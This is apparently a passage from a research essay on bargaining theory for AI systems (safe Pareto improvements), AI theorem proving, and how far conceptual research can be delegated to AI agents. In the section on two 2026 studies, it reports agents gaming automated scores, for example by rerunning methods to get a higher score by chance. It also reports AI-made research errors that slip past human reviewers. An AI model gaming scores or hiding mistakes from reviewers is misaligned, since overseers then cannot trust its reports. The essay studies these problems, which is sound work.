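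That argument works only if the advice rarely does harm. Suppose AI systems would use SPIs in 95% of cases without any advice, and good advice would lead them to use SPIs in a fifth of the remaining cases. The gain is one percentage point, or 0.12 units for each side in the example where a simulated war was worth 12. If the same advice prevented an SPI in just over 1% of the cases where AI systems would otherwise have used one, the gain would disappear. The more likely AI systems are to use SPIs without advice, the more careful people have to be about giving it.

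DiGiovanni accepts that interference could backfire. His example, in the Effective Altruism Forum version of the agenda, is an intervention that makes AI systems delay commitments for too long, including commitments that would have supported SPIs. This risk is one reason CLR focuses on narrow and obvious failures of reasoning rather than trying to change how models bargain in general. Attendees from outside CLR at its February 2026 workshop also stressed the need to test for unambiguously bad behaviour and clear up more of the conceptual confusion. CLR took up this feedback in the agenda, but DiGiovanni says he still needs to think more about how to avoid backfiring.

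Early advice could also lock in a mistaken theory, as might have happened if a company had installed the exploitable 2024 algorithm mentioned earlier. DiGiovanni isn't highly confident that he will still endorse his current formal definitions of participation independence and foreknowledge independence after more thought. If the theory changes, developers can revise a checklist, but they may not be able to revise a commitment that they have built into an AI system and persuaded others to rely on.

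CLR asks companies only to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort, not to implement one now. This is easy to defend for a ban on value changes, since developers could add an exception and otherwise carry on as before. It is harder to defend for surrogate goals. If they work only when adopted before other bargaining commitments, a company that trains and deploys negotiating systems while waiting for better theory is already losing the chance to use one. The company would have to either adopt a surrogate goal based on unfinished theory or keep its AI systems out of serious bargaining until the theory is ready.

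## What AI theorem proving changes

If a company kept its AI systems out of serious bargaining until the theory was ready, AI theorem proving might shorten the wait. Part of the missing theory consists of theorems, and in 2026 AI systems began proving theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. How much this helps depends on how much of the work is proving theorems rather than deciding what to prove.

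### What AI systems can prove

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

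OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI concedes that some of the others may contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised another 14 because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly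 serious ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures this ability under conditions that outsiders can inspect. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked ones he considered important and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

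Epoch AI reported on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had solved 2 of the 68 problems and that four other models had solved none. Astra proved one conjecture for $247 and disproved another for $218 by finding a counterexample. It solved three more in less systematic attempts with larger budgets, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release.

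The benchmark score probably understates what a theorist could get from these models, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. A theorist who accepts ordinary proofs avoids this extra work, but then somebody has to check the proofs by hand.

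A Lean proof also establishes only the statement that someone wrote in Lean, which may differ from the one they had in mind. Epoch therefore sets the statement beforehand, and its software accepts only submissions that prove exactly that statement. Bloom reviewed the statements that AI systems had translated into Lean. Without such precautions, the intended statement and the Lean statement can differ. OpenAI released a Lean proof with its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

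### Computer-checked theorems in economics

Researchers were using computers to check and discover theorems in economic theory long before current AI models. The most popular test case is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a few mild-sounding conditions unless one person dictates the result. In 2009, Tobias Nipkow checked two published proofs of it in Isabelle, a system similar to Lean, and found gaps in the literature. The same year, Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin reduced the theorem to a case with two voters and three options, which a computer could check completely.

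Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss (2011) also automated some of the discovery. They studied how to extend a ranking of single items to a ranking of sets of items. They gave a program 20 conditions that such an extension might satisfy and had it search for combinations that can't all hold together. It found 84 impossibility theorems, some of them new. Marco Caminati and colleagues (2015) used Isabelle in mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. They defined an auction for several goods, proved that it always gives a valid result, and generated working auction software from the definition.

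Bargaining theory for AI systems is more like this work than like the Navier–Stokes problem. Its games are often small and its proofs don't usually need hundreds of pages of earlier mathematics, so writing them in Lean may not take much work once somebody has defined program games there. A computer can also search small games for counterexamples. But Geist and Endriss chose the 20 conditions themselves, and their program could not have determined whether people should care about a condition.

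### Five kinds of work in one paper

A project in bargaining theory involves choosing a model, stating definitions, making conjectures, proving them, and judging what the result means for real systems. The 2024 paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) includes all five steps. The last column of the table gives a rough judgment about each.

| Kind of work | In the 2024 paper | What can show that it went wrong |
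|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Players simultaneously submit programs that can read each other, and each player has beliefs about what the others will submit | Argument, and evidence about how AI systems really bargain |
| Stating definitions | What counts as an SPI and as a program that renegotiates | Examples that the definition wrongly includes or excludes |
| Conjecturing | Players will each prefer to renegotiate, and can do so without first agreeing on one SPI | A counterexample, which a computer may find |
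| Proving | The conjectures follow from assumptions about the players' beliefs | A proof checker |
| Judging | Whether real AI systems would have such beliefs and could read each other's code exactly | Argument and experiments |

The definition of an SPI shows how much can depend on the second row. A change f to the programs p that the players would otherwise use is an SPI on a set P of possible programs if u(f(p)) ≥ u(p) for every player and every p in P, where f(p) is the programs after the change and u is the player's payoff. As DiGiovanni explains, P in Oesterheld and Conitzer's original theory contained only the ways that representatives might play one particular game. This left the gap mentioned earlier, that a player might do better with some other instruction. An AI system would not have closed that gap by proving more theorems from the old definition. The 2024 paper tries to close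 it by allowing P to be any set of programs.

To keep players from insisting on different SPIs, the paper has each player offer a set of possible improvements, none of which is better for the other player than giving in completely. The other player then has no reason to hold out for one. In the example of two assistants choosing a meeting slot, a player gets 1 from giving in and 1 from the third slot. As a result, no player ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands.

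The value of this guarantee depends on the model, but a proof checker would accept the theorem whether or not the guarantee is useful. Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units and a war is worth 10 to each. If each can demand at most 60, a system that concedes fully still gets 40, so the guarantee is valuable. If one can demand all 100, the other gets nothing by conceding fully, so the guarantee doesn't help a system that could get 10 by fighting. If war were worth −50 instead, the guarantee would matter again.

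The proofs also depend on what DiGiovanni and colleagues call non-punishment assumptions. Suppose A offers B a fallback outcome only if B doesn't bargain harder against players who use SPIs. B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder, so A shouldn't expect B to do it. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this argument assumes B has detailed information about A and uses it. B might fear that A could exploit its reaction to those details, and so deliberately consider only whether A uses SPIs. If B doesn't use SPIs itself, it might then demand more from anyone who does. A would then have a reason not to renegotiate, and the theorem, though still true, wouldn't apply.

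DiGiovanni has a broader complaint about game theorists' models, which usually predict that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. DiGiovanni thinks this is a poor starting point for AI bargaining, because the systems could choose from a huge range of conditional commitments and may have good reason not to find out what the other has chosen. Suppose Bob can look up Alice's program on a trusted server before committing to his own. Alice may have written her program to demand more if he looks, since a player who looks is more likely to give way. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking, and his guess about Alice's program may be wrong.

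In the meeting example, if both assistants refuse to yield, both get 0, although either could have got 1 by yielding. Their programs are therefore not a Nash equilibrium. An AI system that listed every equilibrium in which neither side chooses at random would leave out this clash, which the theory is supposed to explain. DiGiovanni would rather ask what beliefs AI systems are likely to have about each other and what they would do given those beliefs.

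DiGiovanni argues that even systems with plenty of data about each other may not predict each other well. Their past dealings may have had much lower stakes, and each system will have changed its own expectations since then, so it is unclear how to extrapolate. Equilibrium can still be a useful assumption, but someone has to argue for it in each case, and a proof can't supply that argument.

### Whether a proof checker would have found the fault in Algorithm 2

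The exploitable algorithm in the 2024 paper is Algorithm 2. One version offers a fallback outcome to any counterpart that uses a certain general kind of renegotiation, however aggressively it does so. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with the objection that a counterpart then has little to lose by being more aggressive.

In an example with invented numbers, A and B have made incompatible demands and are renegotiating. If they fail, each gets 0. B can propose a modest improvement, worth 40 to each side, or a greedy one, worth 55 to B and 25 to A. A's program will accept the modest proposal with probability 0.9 and the greedy one with probability 0.6. B expects 36 from the modest proposal and 33 from the greedy one, so it makes the modest one.

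Now suppose A offers a fallback worth 20 to each side whenever the proposals fail to match. The modest proposal is now worth 36 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 to B, and the greedy one is worth 33 + 0.4 × 20 = 41. B switches to the greedy proposal, and A's expected payoff drops to 23, from 36 without the fallback. If A instead offers the fallback only if B has not become greedier because of it, the greedy proposal is worth 33 again and B goes back to the modest one, which gives each side 38.

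A proof checker probably wouldn't have found this fault. DiGiovanni lists it among objections to the belief assumptions, not as a mistake in a proof. If a theorem assumes that B won't bargain harder against players who use the algorithm, its proof can be valid even though the algorithm gives B a reason to bargain harder. Lean would accept the assumption as a hypothesis and check what follows from it.

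An AI system could have found the fault if a theorist had asked it to prove or disprove the claim "no counterpart gains by renegotiating more aggressively against this algorithm". A counterexample would need only a few numbers, like the ones above, and should be far easier to find than a counterexample to one of Erdős's conjectures. But a theorist who thought to ask this would already have been close to finding the objection.

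Automated proving could help more with the repair. DiGiovanni thinks it looks straightforward to make the offer conditional, but hasn't yet confirmed that this works formally. A theorist could also have an AI system try to prove each theorem again with one assumption removed. A proof would show that the assumption was unnecessary, while a counterexample would show that the theorem needs it and that theorists have to defend it. The agenda still lists several links between assumptions and results as unclear, so such checks would already have some use, though they would not show whether the remaining assumptions are true of AI systems.

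### How much faster a whole project becomes

Suppose proving takes a share s of the time that a project needs, and AI makes it k times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The project then needs (1 − s) + s/k of its original time, so the whole becomes

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. If proving is 40% of the work and becomes 50 times faster, the project becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.008), or about 1.6, times faster. Instant proofs would raise this only to about 1.7, because the other 60% of the work would still remain.

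The 40% is a guess, and the speedup depends heavily on it. With the same k, the project becomes only 1.1 times faster if proving is 10% of the work, but 4.6 times faster if it is 80%. Proving is probably a large share of the work for someone extending a settled theory, and a small share for someone trying to work out whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

Larger gains require AI to speed up the other work too. The table assumes that choosing the model takes 20% of the time, stating definitions 15%, conjecturing 10%, proving 40% and judging 15%. Each row adds to the one above it.

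| What AI makes faster | Speed of the whole project | Time for a four-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 48 months |
| Proving, 50 times | 1.6 | 29 months |
| Conjecturing, 10 times | 1.9 | 25 months |
| Choosing the model and stating definitions, 3 times | 3.5 | 14 months |
| Judging, 3 times | 5.4 | 9 months |

Making modelling and definitions three times faster saves 11 months, more than twice what making conjecturing ten times faster saves. After that, judging takes up more than half of the remaining time. The formula treats the five kinds of work as separate, although they affect each other. A theorist who can learn within hours what follows from a definition will discard bad definitions sooner, so faster proving should speed up modelling somewhat. But it will also produce more results to judge.

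Some evidence suggests that AI systems can make conjectures. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions in the October release. These questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae.

The most direct evidence on modelling and judging is DiGiovanni's earlier remark that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs. He presents it as anecdotal, and the agenda reports no test scores with it. He adds that the models do help with some conceptual tasks. The remark dates from April 2026, before Astra and before the model behind the October release, and DiGiovanni expects that the range of tasks AI can help with might grow quickly. It is still a reason not to infer from the mathematical results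 that the lower rows of the table have already come true. OpenAI's model worked on questions with exact statements, whereas much SPI research consists of finding an exact statement of the question.

Faster theory work also doesn't shorten the steps that come after it. The earlier example of a well-staffed team allowed two years to relax the main assumptions, then 18 months to write advice and get a company to test and adopt it. If AI speeds up only the proving, the two years become about 15 months, and the company adopts the advice in summer 2029 instead of spring 2030. That could matter, since the decision in that example came before 2030. If AI speeds up all five kinds of work as in the last row, the theory takes between four and five months, but the company still doesn't adopt the advice until autumn 2028, mostly because of the time it needs for testing and adoption.

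### Proving by hand or choosing questions

Cheap AI proofs reduce the value of proving things by hand. In the model with d, h and m, a theorem that has already been stated precisely now has an early m, because a trustworthy AI proof may be available soon after anyone asks for one. A theorist who spends six months on such a proof gains at most the time until the AI proof would be available. Epoch's allowance of $300 per attempt is also far less than six months of a theorist's salary. Most propositions about SPIs are probably easier than the problems Bloom selected.

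This doesn't yet hold for every theorem. OpenAI has given no date for releasing its best mathematical model, and a bargaining theorist can't assume the released models are as good. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's view that outsiders should treat claims that a single prompt solved a problem as unverified until they can reproduce them. But a theorist with several years to spare could leave a hard proof for later and work on something else.

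Faster proofs would make good questions more valuable. Suppose a theorist needs one month to pose a question, four months to prove the answer and one month to judge what it means. That makes two results a year. If one question in ten turns out to matter, the theorist produces 0.2 useful results a year. If three in ten matter, the theorist produces 0.6, so choosing better questions adds 0.4 useful results a year. If proofs take almost no time, the theorist gets through six questions a year, and the same improvement adds 1.2.

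This seems to be true in mathematics. Bloom began cataloguing Erdős's problems in 2023, and his website now lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were still unsolved when Epoch announced its benchmark. AI developers could test their models on these problems because mathematicians had spent decades posing them and Bloom had collected them. Epoch still needed his judgment to separate the important ones from those nobody had bothered to try. Bargaining theory for AI is a much younger field with far fewer people, so it has fewer questions ready to give to AI.

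One of DiGiovanni's open questions is whether the 2024 results still hold when one side commits first. Before an AI system can prove that they do, somebody has to decide what the player who moves second knows. That player might see only the other side's commitment, or might also be able to respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind it. Each choice gives a different theorem, and only some of those theorems will describe AI systems that anyone builds.

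However, the argument for good questions weakens if AI systems learn to choose questions as well as people do, because having chosen them early would then be no advantage, just as with proofs. This might happen soon if, as suspected, OpenAI's model already poses its own problems. But a mathematically interesting question can still be useless to an AI developer, so AI systems that learn to pose interesting questions may not learn to pose useful ones.

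Stopping proofs by hand altogether would also be a mistake, because authors learn things by writing a proof, such as which assumption the result depends on most. AI-made proofs may not teach readers as much. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October manuscripts as AI slop, and that the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the one on a favourite problem of his. Mathematicians have thousands of colleagues who could work through 700 manuscripts, but if an AI system produced even 50 new theorems about SPIs, the same few people would have to understand them all and then explain the useful ones to a company.

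On balance, the mathematical results support moving human effort away from long proofs of statements whose formulation is settled and towards developing models and definitions and defending assumptions. Short proofs by hand remain worthwhile when a theorist is still working out exactly what to prove. This shift makes sense even if AI systems take over the conceptual work within a few years, because time spent on long proofs would be wasted in that case too. It matters least if a binding decision is only months away, because a company would then need advice it can act on using existing theory.

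## Preparing questions, data and tests for AI researchers

Even if AI systems become able to do the conceptual part of bargaining theory, theorists might not be able to use them for it. They would need precise questions to give the systems, background material on a subject with very few papers, and a way to tell good work from bad. In the model with d, h and m, a delay in preparing any of these pushes back m, the date on which people can use and trust an AI-made result.

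### Research that nobody can check by experiment or proof

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only check whether a number improved, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they judge whether an experiment was well designed or whether a hypothesis fits the data. He includes mathematics here because people have long been fairly good at judging proofs, even without a computer. In conceptual research, people can't rely mainly on experiments or proofs and have to judge the work by "just thinking about it". His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, which he thinks have a much weaker record of agreement and clear progress.

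Good evaluation makes automation easier because developers can train a model on any signal that separates good work from bad. Without such a signal, a model may learn to exploit its judges' biases, or people may not know how to judge its output. Carlsmith thinks these problems could stop people from getting expert-level research out of models that are capable of it, even if the models aren't trying to deceive anyone.

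He proposes automating the research that people can check and using it to help automate the rest. Automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments on evaluation methods, such as having two models debate a claim in front of a human judge. They could also study how a model's performance carries over from questions that people can check to questions that they can't. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Training a model on level 1 and testing it on level 2 would give some evidence about how it would do on level 3.

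For safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), level 1 might be deciding whether a given change to a game is an SPI, and level 2 finding mistakes that theorists already know about. Level 3 would include open questions, such as whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. The step from level 2 to level 3 is larger here than in physics. A harder physics problem still has a definite answer, but theorists may not agree on what would settle the question about foreknowledge independence. Success at the lower levels would therefore be weaker evidence of ability at level 3 than it is in physics.

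Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could badly mislead people even if the AI systems aren't deliberately sabotaging it. They are concerned with assessments of whether a new model is safe. These depend on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways. People make mistakes in such tasks too, but the paper gives four reasons why mistakes by AI systems may be harder to catch:

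- Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining mistakes tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model it is testing.
- Some AI-made solutions may depend on arguments that no human can follow.
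- AI systems that share weights, data and training methods may share mistakes, so ten papers that agree can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems can produce so much research that reviewers will feel pressure to hurry.

The first reason clearly applies to bargaining theory. Theorists missed the fault in Algorithm 2 when writing the 2024 paper, and training a model to satisfy the same theorists would have done little to prevent such a fault. The fourth also applies, since a theorist might ask several copies of one model an open question and mistake their agreement for confirmation. The third matters less for now, because most arguments about SPIs are short enough for an expert to follow.

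### The same model with and without a score to improve

Two 2026 studies gave research tasks to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and got very different results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used tasks with a measurable goal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used open questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public.

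| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Train small models to reduce a known failure, such as deception or giving in to a user's false beliefs | Answer the central question of an unpublished paper and write a paper about it |
| Number of tasks | 10 | 2 |
| Time | Up to 48 hours, with five agents working in parallel | Six days |
| Judge | Automated tests, including one that the agents never saw | The original authors of each paper |
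| Result | Improvement on the unseen test for all ten failures | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections |

Chen's agents each proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop them. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also caught cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

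The two agents in the other study each had $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. They did almost all the engineering without help, and the papers' authors thought their first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents gave them up after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

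Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which accepted none in fifteen rounds. The reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the reviewer would have recognised a good paper, since the agents never gave it one. They repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems.

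Two questions are a very small sample. The judges also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the design. The two studies also differ in their software and subject matter, so the score may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results fit Carlsmith's distinction. Both studies came out before GPT-6 Astra.

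The success of Chen's agents should carry over to the parts of bargaining research where results can be scored. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) plans to build tests of whether models endorse commitments that would rule out an SPI. Agents could use such a test to search for training data that makes a model endorse these commitments less often. But they could not tell from the score whether CLR had counted the right commitments as mistakes.

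The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found are more relevant to open theoretical questions, where a researcher must also decide what would count as an answer. Bargaining theory has an advantage over the papers in their study because a proof can expose some bad reasoning. But theorists probably spend more of their time replacing approaches that don't work, and the agents were bad at this. An agent asked whether foreknowledge independence is necessary might find three small games in which it isn't and present this as a general answer.

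### What CLR wants to have ready

In an agenda for CLR, DiGiovanni expects two obstacles to delegating SPI research. The first is finding out which tasks AI systems do reliably when their work takes a long time to check. The second is a lack of data, background material and tools specific to SPIs. Carlsmith warns about the same kind of shortage in alignment research, a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. Models also tend to do much better on a task after someone has put tedious effort into that specific task.

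CLR's response to the first obstacle is a benchmark, which it is now developing. DiGiovanni wants to use it to decide which tasks an AI system can do from start to finish. For the others, it should show how to break the task up and when the system should stop and consult a person. The examples he gives of what it would cover are:

- finding places in a complex document where the writer uses SPI concepts carelessly, and separating the claims that the writer has run together
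- telling important objections from those that are irrelevant or only look plausible
- reproducing unpublished results, for example by finding and fixing errors in theoretical claims
- formalising and proving results about SPIs
- helping to evaluate other models' or people's work on any of these tasks.

Unpublished results make good tests because the theorists know the answer and it can't be in the model's training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest the same kind of test, using human research finished after the model's training cutoff. But a small field has few unpublished results, and each one stops being useful as a test once a model could have been trained on it. Proving is the easiest of these tasks to score, and also the one AI systems have already improved at most.

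Telling good objections from bad ones is harder to score. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to do it without knowing which conclusion is right. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as decision theory, ethics and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target was and how successfully it attacked that target. The idea is that people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree on whether an objection to it is good.

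This seems to work fairly well. Between four and six experts rated each critique in a sample of up to 52, first separately and then again after seven or eight hours of meetings. By the end, they had reduced almost all their large disagreements to 0.3 or less, and only three remained large. The disagreements that were hardest to resolve were usually about what a text meant. But the experts all knew each other's work, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have agreed less.

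They also tested models from 2025 and earlier. On a combined measure, GPT-5 had an error of 0.208 against Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.139 for Oesterheld on the same critiques. In one of its largest mistakes, Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 to a critique that the experts rated at 0.05 or lower. The critique objected that a premise already contained a moral claim, but the premise only reported that somebody believed one. A model could also score well on the experts' own long critiques without assessing their arguments, because these critiques were nearly always strong and had a recognisable style.

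CLR wants to collect similar material on SPIs, as a by-product of its ordinary research where possible. This would include instructions that worked well, helpful exchanges with AI systems, and arguments that look convincing but have a subtle flaw. Annotating such examples takes time. Cooper and colleagues made 1,458 ratings, each taking about 5 to 15 minutes when the texts were short. At that pace, the ratings alone would take 120 to 365 hours, a large commitment for a field with so few people. DiGiovanni hopes to save time with tools that collect examples automatically. He would also concentrate on tasks that may suit AI systems especially well, such as checking whether a large body of arguments is consistent.

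The remaining preparation is to list open questions that are precise enough to delegate and to write down what makes an answer good. An AI system could easily check some of these criteria, such as whether a new definition gives the expected result on every standard example. It is harder to check whether the definition captures what matters, so theorists would have to explain their standards for that more fully.

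### One question made precise

"Is foreknowledge independence necessary?" is a poor question to give to an AI system. It doesn't say what the condition might be necessary for, and a capable model could write a plausible essay on either side. A narrower version might ask whether an agent can be worse off because its counterpart was counting on an SPI. The earlier example of A and B dividing 100 units can make this precise:

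- A demands either 50 or 60. B accepts a demand of 50 with probability 0.9 and a demand of 60 with probability 0.7, whatever kind of war would follow a refusal.
- If B refuses, they fight. A real war is worth 10 to each side. With the SPI, they fight a simulated war worth s to each side, where s is between 10 and 50.
- A expects B to join the SPI, chooses the better demand on that assumption, and sticks to it whatever B does.
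- For which values of s is B worse off after joining than if A had expected B to stay out, and B had done so?

If A expected B to stay out, A would demand 50 and B would get 46, as in the earlier example. If A expects B to join, A expects 45 + 0.1s from demanding 50 and 42 + 0.3s from demanding 60, so it demands 60 once s is above 15. B then gets 28 + 0.3s, which is never more than 43, so B is worse off than if A had expected it to stay out. If s is below 15, A still demands 50 and B gets 45 + 0.1s, which is at least 46. Making war slightly less destructive therefore helps B, but making it much less destructive hurts B because A demands more.

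A theorist could use a program to check the answer's threshold of 15. The program can also change a number in the question, in case the original was in the model's training data. For example, if B accepts a demand of 60 only half the time, the threshold rises to 37.5.

Next, the theorist could ask the model to assess a flawed argument: "B joins the SPI freely, so the SPI can't have made B worse off." As in the earlier example, B gains by joining once A has demanded 60, but would have done better if A had not been counting on the SPI. The argument confuses the case where B refuses to join with the case where A doesn't expect B to join. DiGiovanni's first example of a benchmark task is about this kind of confusion. A model could call the argument "too simple" without understanding why it fails, so it should pass only if it compares B's outcome with both cases.

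Finally, the theorist could ask which assumption most needs defending. A good answer would be that B's acceptance rates probably aren't fixed, since B has less reason to accept 40 units if refusing leads only to a simulated war. A person would have to mark this part, but it should take only a few minutes.

None of this settles whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. A model that passed could then get a harder problem, in which B chooses its acceptance rates after learning s and the model must work out when both sides gain even though A violates the condition. The theorist wouldn't know the answer in advance. A proof checker could verify the mathematics, but the theorist would still have to judge whether B behaves as a real AI system might.

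### How long the preparation would stay useful

Better models could make much of this work obsolete. Chen and colleagues had agents start from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs performed about equally well. Human advice on how to approach a problem may therefore already add little when the agents can measure their own progress.

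But Chen's agents still depended on people to prepare the tests. Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. The agents also seemed to benefit from background material. They achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement in a run with the usual survey of earlier research and 20.7% in a run without it. One run of each is weak evidence, though. AI agents had written that survey from a large published literature. They couldn't do the same for SPIs if much of what the theorists know is in private notes.

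The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" is that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human expertise. DiGiovanni wants to avoid preparation that this would soon make obsolete. CLR therefore plans to practise using current models and note which difficulties come from missing data, missing tools or unusual standards of quality, which better models won't fix by themselves. This is sensible, but it favours answer keys and records of expert disagreement, which should last longer than detailed instructions for getting a particular model to reason well. In the model with d, h and m, groundwork helps only if the decision falls within the time it saves, so instructions that the next AI model doesn't need would be worth nothing.

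Tests also become less useful as models improve. Cooper and colleagues thought the best models were already getting close to expert performance on their dataset, and planned to add harder arguments. Even so, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a paper by other researchers, uses up to 747 human-written critiques from Cooper and colleagues to test how well models rate arguments.

Another worry is that a benchmark for conceptual reasoning could help companies make their models more capable in general. CLR's default plan is to use its benchmark internally and not offer it to AI companies as a training target. This reduces the risk, but it also means the benchmark would only help CLR decide which AI work to trust, and companies couldn't use it to train models that are better at SPI research.

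Cooper and colleagues, by contrast, want to make AI better at conceptual reasoning. They place their project among proposals to speed up skills that are likely to do good, and perhaps ones that aren't closely tied to general capabilities. Their results cast some doubt on whether conceptual reasoning is only loosely tied to general capabilities, since generally more capable models also tended to rate arguments better. That doesn't show that training on the arguments would make a model better at other things, but it makes CLR's caution reasonable.

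The most serious worry may be that human theorists will pass on their own mistakes. If they write a hundred questions using a bad definition, AI systems could answer all of them correctly and the answers would still be useless. The agenda doesn't directly address this, though DiGiovanni calls his definitions of participation independence and foreknowledge independence provisional. Kirgis and colleagues give a reason to take the problem seriously, since they link their agents' failures to a known weakness of language models, that they often don't question the premise of a request. In the question about A and B, a theorist who left out the final test could get the right threshold and never learn that the assumption of fixed acceptance rates was doubtful.

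Theorists could reduce this risk with fairly little effort. They could keep the original vague question alongside each precise version and note why they chose its definitions. They could include some questions for which the right answer is that the question rests on a bad assumption. They could also give several different models only the vague question and compare the definitions the models choose. If these differ from the theorists' own, it would be worth finding out why before delegating a hundred questions that depend on the theorists' definitions.

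## Choosing work under uncertain timelines

Theorists have to choose between groundwork and other research without knowing which timelines are right. The model's four cases show how much that choice depends on the timeline.

### How two forecasts reverse the ranking

Suppose two people give the cases these illustrative probabilities:

| | What pays | Fast timelines | Slow timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
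| Case 1 | Groundwork only | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Case 2 | Direct theory only | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Case 3 | Neither | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Case 4 | Direct theory only | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Chance that direct theory pays | | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Chance that groundwork pays | | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If the work has a benefit of 12 units and a 0.25 chance of being correct and relevant, groundwork is worth 1.8 units to the person with fast timelines, and direct theory is worth 0.75. For the person with slow timelines, groundwork is worth 0.3 units and direct theory is worth 1.8. The two should therefore choose different work, even if they agree about everything except timelines.

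Other disagreements could reverse the ranking again. If the first person thought groundwork had only a 0.1 chance of being useful, perhaps because the theorists' definitions are poor, it would be worth 0.72 units, slightly less than direct theory. If the second person thought one set of tests and questions would help AI systems produce seven results of equal value, groundwork would be worth 2.1 units, more than direct theory. In general, each person should compare the two options by multiplying benefit by chance of success. The first should switch if this product is more than 2.4 times as large for direct theory as for groundwork, and the second should switch if it is more than six times as large for groundwork as for direct theory.

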